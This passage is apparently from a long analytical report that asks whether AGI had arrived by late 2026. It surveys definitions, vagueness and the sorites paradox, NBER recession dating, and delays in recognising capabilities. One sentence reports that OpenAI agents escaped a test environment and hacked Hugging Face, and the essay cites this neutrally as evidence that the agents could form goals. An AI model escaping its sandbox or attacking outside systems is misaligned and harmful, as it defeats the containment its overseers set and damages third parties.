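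They also set aside the view that nobody, including humans, has general intelligence, calling it "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is an odd description, since Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, defends the view. But their conclusion doesn't depend on rejecting it. If people lack general intelligence, Chen's conditional claim is still true, though much less interesting.

### Does it need goals of its own, or a body?

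Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them flexibly. He thinks this idea is plausible and would rule out language models in principle. Chen and colleagues agree that the models don't act unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to assign a task, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They say the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Conner says he would press a student who wrote this for much more argument.

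The oracle does show that a system needn't choose its own ultimate aims. An employee who works only on what the boss assigns is no less intelligent for it. But anyone who carries out a long assignment has to notice when the plan has failed and set a new intermediate goal, which the oracle never does. This ability can be tested, and by 2026 AI systems clearly had it to some extent. Information Age reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which suggests that they could form new goals in a new situation. Conner's objection therefore fails as a claim about what language models could ever do. Autonomy still matters for OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

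On embodiment, Daniel Story's objection is still the hardest for Chen and colleagues to answer. He argues that they define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then leave out the tasks that need a body. A disembodied alien might be highly intelligent and still fail their definition.

Johnson reports their argument that humans don't lack general intelligence just because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. But their definition refers to human tasks, which don't include controlling eight arms but arguably do include tying a shoelace. They could avoid the problem by claiming only that current models are generally intelligent at work that people do with words, symbols and screens. That claim is narrower and easier to defend, though less striking.

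### Does it matter how much training it needed?

Children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against the model, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the comparison ignores the size of the difference. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model relies on the sheer amount of data.

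The two chess masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would bet on the one who learns faster. General intelligence is partly the ability to cope with things one hasn't learned yet, so speed of learning matters more than the analogy implies.

Models can also learn after training, though. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI games while playing them, and usually needed fewer moves than people did. A system can therefore need an enormous amount of data to become competent and still pick up new tasks quickly. This objection is ambiguous unless the person raising it specifies which kind of learning they mean.

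Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than people and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. People would fail this standard, so it isn't a fair minimum for general intelligence, though it might describe an ideal design for an intelligent machine.

### Do its mistakes and methods count against it?

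Chen and colleagues say that hallucinations don't disqualify a model, because people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Freschi replies that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly what the limits of their knowledge are, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the material was explicitly uncertain. This supports a reasonable objection to calling current systems AGI, that a system that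 can't tell when it is guessing is less useful and perhaps less intelligent. Pointing out that humans make mistakes too doesn't answer that objection. The study dates from 2025, so somebody should repeat it with newer models.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do it with new photographs too. This doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so a model's good answers may not involve judgement or understanding.

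Part of this objection conflicts with the rest of their case. They accuse Chen and colleagues of abandoning the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of that meaning. But Legg and Hutter score an agent only on the rewards it collects, whatever its inner workings. Anyone who adopts their definition has to accept a machine that succeeds by strange methods. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that if passing a test isn't enough, critics should improve the test instead of also specifying how to build the machine.

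The pigeons are still a good warning about narrow tests, but the evidence that they aren't generally intelligent is also behavioural, since they fail at so many other tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that models do well on tests but get worse when the conditions change slightly. They cite medical models that kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, which suggests that the models weren't using it. How often this still happens is a factual question, and probably the most important one in this dispute.

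### Is general intelligence the same thing as AGI?

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, criticises Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI". According to the post, people adopted the term "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI after marketers had labelled all sorts of machine learning "AI". The term now brings to mind superintelligence or an android like Commander Data from *Star Trek*. A reader could therefore accept that a chatbot has some general intelligence but be misled by the claim that AGI exists.

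The historical argument is only partly right. Goertzel's circle chose the term "AGI" in about 2002 to distinguish broad machines from narrow ones, and the literal meaning of the words fits Chen and colleagues' use. But many people now take it to mean "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues explicitly separate the two, but someone who sees only the headline may well be misled.

### September 2026

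OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was really created. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, "and I think it might be about this model." Fried reports that Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide. According to an account quoted by Siegler, when reporters asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he linked the "AGI era" to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would.

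Brockman was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a "point in time that everyone agrees" was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

That is partly a prediction about public opinion. If people's thresholds are spread out and models keep improving, some model will eventually be the first to pass more than half of them, even if it is only slightly better than the model before. A survey could show whether this had happened, but not whether people's thresholds were sensible.

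Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra.

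*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In one of them, on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a definition he didn't mention in September. Huang's March declaration and the claim that Astra brought about AGI can't both be true.

In his *Hot take*, published the day Astra was released, Gary Marcus called it impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he said that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

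Marcus was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes this and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, which is based on a well-educated adult, but he now pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

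Marcus did not invent a new standard for Astra, because he and Brundage published their list in December 2024, before the Hendrycks definition appeared. But Forrester is right that the two standards differ, since few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Marcus and Brundage say they drew the tasks from two of Marcus's essays, one with criteria for AGI and one with criteria for matching leading humans, so the list combines both kinds of criteria. Marcus's position would be clearer if he said which tasks he considers necessary for AGI.

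Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is a strange argument against AGI, because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher and a machine that could do everything he can would meet almost any definition based on human ability. He was presumably talking only about the work he had given it. The lack of a creative spark is a more serious objection, though he would need to say what would count as having one. He had been similarly impressed but unconvinced a year earlier, when TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reported that he found that model useful for formatting papers and working through mathematics.

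Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This prediction can be tested, and it is probably right if physical tasks count. But his standard, matching "all human cognitive capabilities", is stricter than most definitions that researchers have proposed. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said the available evidence couldn't show that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. By the same reasoning, the evidence couldn't show that Astra isn't AGI.

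Information Age reports that before the launch Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", then said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

The AGI Society, which has links to the AGI conference and journal, published its own assessment on 10 September. The society says that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase isn't in the remarks that Fried and Forlini quote from the briefing. The society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It had to use results from earlier OpenAI models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The society stressed that no test of AGI is generally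 accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

### What the newest models can do

Mathematics provides the best evidence for the claim that AGI is here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Within days, OpenAI also disclosed an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down earlier AI proofs as quick recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that may have stayed open because they were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, and if recombining known ideas can solve it, recombination is a more impressive ability than they suggested.

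AGI Society points out that no single system produced all of these achievements. Astra verified the Navier–Stokes solution, but a stronger internal model found it, and Claude had a mathematician's help with the Riemann hypothesis. Combining the best results of several systems and their human partners can make "AI" look more general than any single system is.

**Computer use** is less complete. In demonstrations Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. But AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An assistant who failed at more than a quarter of the computer tasks you gave them would need a lot of checking. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg he had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor,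 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers also worry that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts.

Whether AI can do **ordinary professional work** is harder to judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which the best systems could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and a 2025 estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. These figures are too old to be much use in judging Astra. Huang's definition from March sets a simpler test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically pass it, but that this is "a hypothetical" until one person builds a billion-dollar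 business with an AI model or an agent builds one alone.

If AI systems did poorly at work, that wouldn't refute Chen and colleagues, who ask only for the kind of intelligence that individual people have, because plenty of intelligent people would be bad at most jobs. It would be stronger evidence against the claim that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's failures at computer use are already some evidence against that claim, since so much office work is done on a computer.

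Halperin looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates (rates after inflation). As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to raise them by about one point. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes some of this to spending on AI. However, he cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi in which long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases, which suggests that the releases disappointed investors. This evidence is indirect at best, because investors might expect AGI to have modest effects on growth, or might be wrong.

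For AI systems, **learning after deployment** still mostly means taking notes. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI would require a model that learns continuously, Brockman said it shouldn't matter whether memories are in the model's internal settings or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to what people need. He thought scratchpads had worked surprisingly well. His argument seems right in principle, since people also write things down, but notes are better for keeping facts than for acquiring a skill. A new employee who reads an excellent handbook every morning but otherwise remembers nothing from previous days will probably not improve much over a year.

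Brockman also said that some of the guidance OpenAI wrote for its models now makes Astra's work worse, because Astra finds better methods by itself. This shows that a new model is better than the old ones, but not that any model got better at its job after release. Nobody appears to have published the evidence that would help most, a trial in which a model and a newly hired person did the same job for several months and judges compared how much each improved.

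**Physical tasks** offer the least support for the claim that current AI matches human abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that some models were already connected to robotic sensors and motors, but they called manual labour a major challenge for even the most sophisticated AI. AGI Society lists research that could help to measure progress since then, including work on robots in open-ended surroundings and Waymo's comparisons of crash rates between its driverless cars and human drivers. But a driverless car is a separate system built for one job, so its safety record is not evidence that Astra could drive. Wozniak's coffee test would be more relevant if somebody ran it with a robot controlled by a language model.

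### Which definitions do they meet?

Some of these disagreements would disappear if people stopped using the term "AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Bach, for example, could probably agree on how much data a model needs and which tasks it can do, and still disagree about whether to call it generally intelligent. People could still disagree about Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds, because it concerns what Astra can do. The table shows which parts of the main definitions are about the use of the term and which are about what systems can do.

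| Definition of AGI | Status in early December 2026 | What is still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | **Met** by 2023 | Words: whether AGI must also be good at its tasks |
| Breadth and depth, judged by behaviour (Chen and colleagues) | **Met** for much work with words and symbols, unmet if bodily skills count | Both: how well models cope with unfamiliar conditions, and which tasks are "cognitive" |
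| Success across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | **Untestable** exactly, with no threshold | Words: what score would be enough |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | **Untested** overall. Astra learned new games efficiently, but outsiders don't know what it practised on | Both: what was in the training data, and how efficient is enough |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | **Untested** across the whole economy, though models still fail many computer tasks | Both: how reliable models are at real jobs, and what "most" means |
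| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | **Untestable** as written | Words: smarter than whom, and at what |
| Emerging AGI (Google DeepMind's levels) | **Met** by 2023 | Words: whether this level deserves the name |
| Competent AGI (Google DeepMind's levels) | **Untested** across a full range of tasks | Mostly facts: whether models match the median skilled adult at most tasks |
| Full marks in ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | **Unmet** by GPT-5, **untested** for the models of 2026 | Mostly facts: above all, long-term memory |
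| Beating the median adult in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | **Untested** | Mostly facts: good tests don't yet exist for some faculties |
| Creating a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | **Unmet**, as far as is known | Mostly facts: whether a model can do it, and with how much help |
| Superintelligence, as many people now use "AGI" | **Unmet** | Words: whether this is what "AGI" means |

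The loudest argument, over whether AGI is "here", is mostly about how to define AGI. Brockman and Marcus both think that Astra is a real advance, and neither has said that it can do everything a person can. The narrower, factual disagreement is about how far the models' successes carry over to messy, unfamiliar work, and whether the models get better at a job by doing it. More testing could settle much of that, and an obvious first step would be to grade a 2026 model on the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-5.

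## Is there a moment at which AGI arrives?

Even if everyone adopted the same definition of AGI and tested every model against it, there might be no moment at which AGI arrived. AI often improves gradually, and no small improvement seems enough to turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is.

### A row of 1,000 models

Imagine 1,000 AI models in a row, and 1,000 kinds of mental work that people do for a living. The first model can do one kind of work, the second can do that and one more, and so on up to the last, which can do them all. Two claims about the row seem hard to deny:

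1. The first model is not AGI.
2. If a model is not AGI, a model that can do just one more kind of work is not AGI either.

But anyone who applies the second claim 999 times has to conclude that the last model isn't AGI, although it can do everything. The reasoning also works in reverse. If the last model is AGI, and losing one kind of work never makes the difference, then the first model is AGI too, although it can only do payroll.

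Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the classic version, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides (4th century BC). One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to make the difference, so a million grains are not a heap. Vague words such as "bald", "tall" and "old" lead to the same paradox because they have no clear boundary.

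A committee could escape the paradox by declaring that a model is AGI if it can do at least 900 kinds of work. The second claim would then be false of the 899th model. But the committee would have chosen that boundary rather than discovered it, and the models on either side would be almost identical.

The vagueness of "AGI" doesn't by itself rule out a moment of arrival, because developers could skip most of the intermediate stages. If the best model went from doing 300 kinds of work to doing 950 in a single release, nearly everyone might agree on the date. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose very fast in 2026, but over several releases and on only one type of task.

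### Is there a hidden boundary?

Most philosophers who write about the paradox reject the second claim, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Supporters of the epistemic theory, such as Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, the 612th model might be the first AGI. People's use of the word fixes the boundary, but nobody can know everything about that use or exactly how it fixes the boundary.

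On this theory, knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who says that model 612 is AGI is right only by luck, because they would probably have said the same about model 611, which isn't. Suppose the margin is 20 models and a company releases one model a month. Nobody could then know that any model was AGI until model 632, released 20 months after the first AGI. Recognition would lag even if everyone had tested every model perfectly.

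Hindsight would help only a little. People in 2050 could know that AGI had arrived by model 632, but not that model 612 was the first. "AGI" might also have a looser meaning by then, which could put its boundary at model 500. In that case, their earlier date would not show that ours was wrong.

Supporters of a rival theory, supervaluationism, deny that there is a hidden boundary. They hold that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the reasonable thresholds for AGI run from 500 kinds of work to 900. Then it is false that model 400 is AGI, true that model 950 is, and neither true nor false that model 700 is. Oddly, it is still true that some model was the first AGI, because that holds wherever the threshold is set, but it is not true of any particular model.

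If supervaluationists are right, there is no fact about whether model 700 is AGI for people to discover in hindsight. They may later agree to call it AGI, but they will be choosing a threshold. Only models from 900 onwards can be recognised late in the strict sense, because they are AGI on every reasonable reading of the term, whether or not anyone notices.

A common objection to adding a category of borderline cases is that it replaces one suspicious boundary with two. *Vagueness and linguistics* (van Rooij, 2011) describes the complaint that a line between clear and borderline cases is just as unnatural as a line between tall and not tall. Likewise, if nobody can identify the first AGI, nobody can identify the first model that is clearly AGI, so we can't find a moment of arrival by waiting until AGI is beyond doubt.

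Even defenders of the hidden boundary admit that it is hard to believe in. It is especially hard to believe in for "AGI", because people who use the term can't agree on whether it applied to the chatbots of 2023. It is difficult to see how their use of it could set the boundary at model 612 rather than model 613. But the choice between the theories matters less here than one might expect. The University of Leeds' *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* notes that much of the literature holds that borderline cases block knowledge. If so, nobody will ever identify the first AGI under either theory, and the theories differ on whether there was a fact for people to miss.

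The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes relative borderline cases, which only look borderline because people lack the means to settle them, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. If nobody has tested whether a particular model can do a bookkeeper's job for three months, that is a relative case, and people could discover the answer by running the trial. But even after every trial had finished, it would still be open whether doing 700 kinds of work out of 1,000 is enough for "general" intelligence, which makes that an absolute case.

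### Why an uneven profile makes it worse

The row of models was also unrealistic because everyone could agree on its order. Van Rooij points out that being tall depends only on height, whereas being clever depends on several things. People who disagree about who counts as tall would still rank everyone's height in the same order, but they might rank cleverness differently. "AGI" is more like "clever", so people might also disagree about the order of the models.

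Suppose three AI systems have these scores out of 100 for three abilities:

| | Mathematics | Using office software | Learning a new job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| System B | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| System C | 60 | 30 | 90 |

D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss several rules for combining abilities like these in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. A cautious rule ranks one system at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on every ability. None of these three systems does at least as well as another on every ability, so the rule leaves them unranked.

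Another rule ranks one system above another if it does better on more of the abilities. B beats A on two out of three, C beats B on two out of three, and A beats C on two out of three, so the ranking is circular. Suppose people agree that A falls just short of AGI, and then call B the first AGI because it is better than A. They would have to call C an AGI too, because it is better than B. But A is better than C, so they would also have to call A an AGI, which contradicts what they first agreed.

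All three systems have a total score of 180. A comes first if mathematics counts double, B if office software does, and C if learning does.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden connect this problem to economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If we know only how the systems rank on each ability, no rule can always combine those rankings into a consistent overall order while satisfying a few reasonable conditions, such as not letting one ability decide everything. Using scores instead of ranks avoids the contradiction, but we must still choose among many acceptable weights and between kinds of average.

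Some philosophers conclude that neither of two such systems has to be at least as good as the other overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suspect that one usually is, but that it is vague which one. If they are right, "AGI" is vague both in how systems rank and in where to draw the line.

Models from different companies are often harder to rank than successive models from one company, because a company's new model tends to be better than its last at most things. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, but ranked only third on a broader index of benchmarks.

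*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some researchers object to forecasting AGI's arrival at all because there is no single quantity to track and no agreement on how to combine the many that exist. The report recommends tracking several abilities separately instead of giving up on forecasts. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in February 2026 that people can "escape this vision of an AGI moment" if AI's abilities remain so uneven. He worried that a system could be very weak in some ways and already dangerous in others, in which case waiting for AGI would mean waiting too long.

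### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, which contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion left nobody on the Manhattan Project in doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither an unmistakable demonstration nor an immediate effect from AGI. They think no particular level of ability has special significance, and that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did. They argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

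Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that definitions based on work describe the world as much as the AI system. However capable a system is, for example, it can't outperform a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on human subjects. They conclude that people can only meaningfully judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI. This differs from late recognition, because whether the system counts as AGI depends partly on what people do with it after its release.

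Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow effects seems right for many technologies, but it shows only that the *impact* of AGI may not arrive at a single moment. Historians can date an early electric generator even though factories took decades to make good use of electricity. Similarly, someone who defines AGI by what a system can do under fixed conditions could date it without knowing its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a date would be of little use. They allow that AI that keeps improving itself might bring sudden changes, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this, since a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself.

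Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was helpful when it was new, because no system was near any part of the cloud and it was enough to point people away from narrow programs such as spam filters. Today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term brings different things to mind for different people. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

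Toner would replace "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A broad term becomes less useful as the goal gets closer, just as someone in Tokyo can say they are going to London, but someone already in the London suburbs has to name a street. These milestones are somewhat vague too, but each comes with a reason to care about it. For instance, a self-sufficient AI could do without people altogether.

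In a December 2025 podcast interview, Sam Altman proposed that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", with little effect on the world so far (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*). He described a "fuzzy period" in which only some people think AGI exists. He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he suggested defining as a system that could serve as US president, or run a major company or a very large laboratory, better than any person could, even a person assisted by AI.

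Altman's proposal dates AGI by convention, since he was asking people to agree on something rather than reporting a discovery. It fits badly with Brockman's suggestion, about nine months later, that AGI dates from around the release of Astra. Gizmodo reports that in 2026 Altman first called AGI "not a super useful term" and then said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". It suspects that OpenAI plays such terms up or down to suit its position against competitors. Siegler finds it telling that Altman and Brockman were already describing the present as if looking back on it, and doubts that there will be one moment when AI changes everything.

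### Clear cases on both sides

A vague boundary still leaves many clear cases. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, although no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Similarly, Deep Blue was clearly not AGI, while a system that matched the best humans at everything, including physical work, clearly would be, however its abilities were weighted. People looking back could therefore be sure that AGI had arrived after one date and before another.

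How much this helps depends on how far apart the dates are. If AI entered the borderline zone in 2023 and left it in 2028, "the mid-2020s" would be precise enough for most history books. But if some abilities develop much later than others, AI could stay in the borderline zone until the slowest one catches up. If robots could not reliably make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens until 2045, people could still be arguing then about whether AGI had arrived, long after AI had transformed office work.

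### How economists date recessions

People do manage to date some vague events. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant and widespread fall in economic activity that goes on for more than a few months. "Significant" and "a few" are no more precise than the "most" in OpenAI's charter. The committee works roughly as follows:

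1. It follows monthly figures for income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed weights.
2. It looks for a peak, the month after which activity declines, and later for a trough, the month after which activity recovers.
3. It considers how deep, widespread and long the decline was. Each of these matters, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weaker result on another.
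4. It waits until the turning point is beyond doubt and the statistical agencies have had time to revise their figures.

The waiting produces long delays:

| Turning point | Date of announcement | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |
| Trough, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months |

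Americans had been living through a recession for almost a year when the National Bureau of Economic Research's dating committee announced it in December 2008. In 2020 the collapse was so deep and widespread that the committee was willing to call it a recession even if it turned out to be brief. It announced in June that a recession had begun. The recession had already ended in April, but the committee did not confirm this until July 2021.

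The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee identifies the month of the economic peak and does not claim to find the precise moment at which a recession starts. It has never changed a date since its creation in 1978. So retrospective dating can work with vague criteria, no fixed weights for the indicators and no exact moment.

AGI is harder to date than a recession, partly because it has no clear turning point. A recession begins when the economy stops growing and starts to shrink, so the committee that dates recessions can look for the month when that happened. AI abilities have mostly kept rising, and AGI is a level somewhere on the way up, with nothing in the curve to mark it. If AI took over AI research and progress suddenly became several times faster, people could date that acceleration more easily, but they would not be dating AGI itself.

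The economic figures also tend to turn at around the same time. After the 2007–2009 recession, employment on company payrolls reached its lowest point eight months after the date the committee chose for the trough, so the committee was choosing between dates only months apart. The popular rule that a recession means two consecutive quarters of falling output usually identifies the same recessions as the committee, though it misses the one in 2001. The abilities people associate with AGI, by contrast, may reach human level decades apart, so different definitions may give dates that are decades apart too.

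Government agencies and other organisations publish the economic figures every month, and the committee can compare this year's figures with those from decades ago. AI has no such record, because researchers replace saturated benchmarks, harnesses change, and companies withdraw old models before anyone has tested them on new tasks.

There is also no body whose date for AGI most people would accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that more evidence won't produce agreement, because "general intelligence" resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Competent people disagree endlessly about such concepts, which come from areas like politics and art, because the words are used to express approval as well as to describe. That can't fully explain the lack of an accepted date, since "recession" is a loaded word too and the committee's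 dates are still the standard ones, though they took a long time to become standard. The NBER published its first dates in 1929, and the Department of Commerce did not start printing them until 1961. By then economists had practised on many recessions, whereas people trying to date AGI would have only one case.

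## Why might AGI go unrecognised after it exists?

Suppose that a criterion for AGI has a definite threshold and that an AI system met it this morning. Its developer still has to release it, or at least tell people about it, and others have to work out how to get the best from it and measure the result. Many people will also want to see an effect on the economy, and they may disagree about what they see. Recognition can stall at any of these stages, and there is some evidence of how long each one takes.

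### Release

In the Stratechery interview, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 "in August or so" of 2022. The public got it about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, partly to test the infrastructure that GPT-4 would need. ChatGPT astonished the public, but OpenAI's staff had already had a much better model for about three months. Brockman says it was obvious from their first conversation with GPT-4 that it would change the world.

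Outsiders know little about the unreleased models of 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

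In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tried to estimate the gap between unreleased and public models from a graph that METR published. dprkay found that two unreleased Anthropic models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models from the same dates. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so the difference amounts to about three weeks of progress. This is one person's reading of one company's data, and it doesn't cover models that aren't on the graph.

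Secrecy could make this stage much longer. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and most of the world learned what such research had led to only after the bombing of Hiroshima 32 months later. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gave substantial probability to AGI arriving in the same way, with few signs outside the project that built it. A company that needs customers has more reason to publish than an army does, though it might prefer to delay selling a very capable model and use it to build the next one first.

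### Elicitation

A released model may have abilities that nobody has found out how to use. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a model OpenAI had released earlier that year from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems. Anyone who had tested the model without those words would have wrongly concluded that it was bad at arithmetic.

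Tools and memory affect a model's performance, as prompts do. In July 2026, turning on two memory settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can misjudge which tools will help. Brockman said that two years earlier OpenAI would have expected models to need an enormous working memory, but a much smaller one worked surprisingly well when models could write notes in a scratchpad.

Having many users doesn't guarantee that somebody will find a hidden ability. About a billion people use ChatGPT, but Brockman doubts that those who use it in place of a search engine benefit much directly from a more intelligent model. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe will get a good one from either the old or the new model.

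This stage counts as a recognition lag only if the criterion for AGI applies to the model alone. Suppose a model would pass if it had a certain memory tool, but nobody writes the tool for another six months. By that criterion, AGI existed for six months before anyone noticed. If the criterion instead applies to the model together with its harness, there was no lag, because AGI did not exist until somebody wrote the tool.

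### Measurement

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation works:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
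2. It chooses a harness for the AI model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The model attempts each of the main tasks six times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

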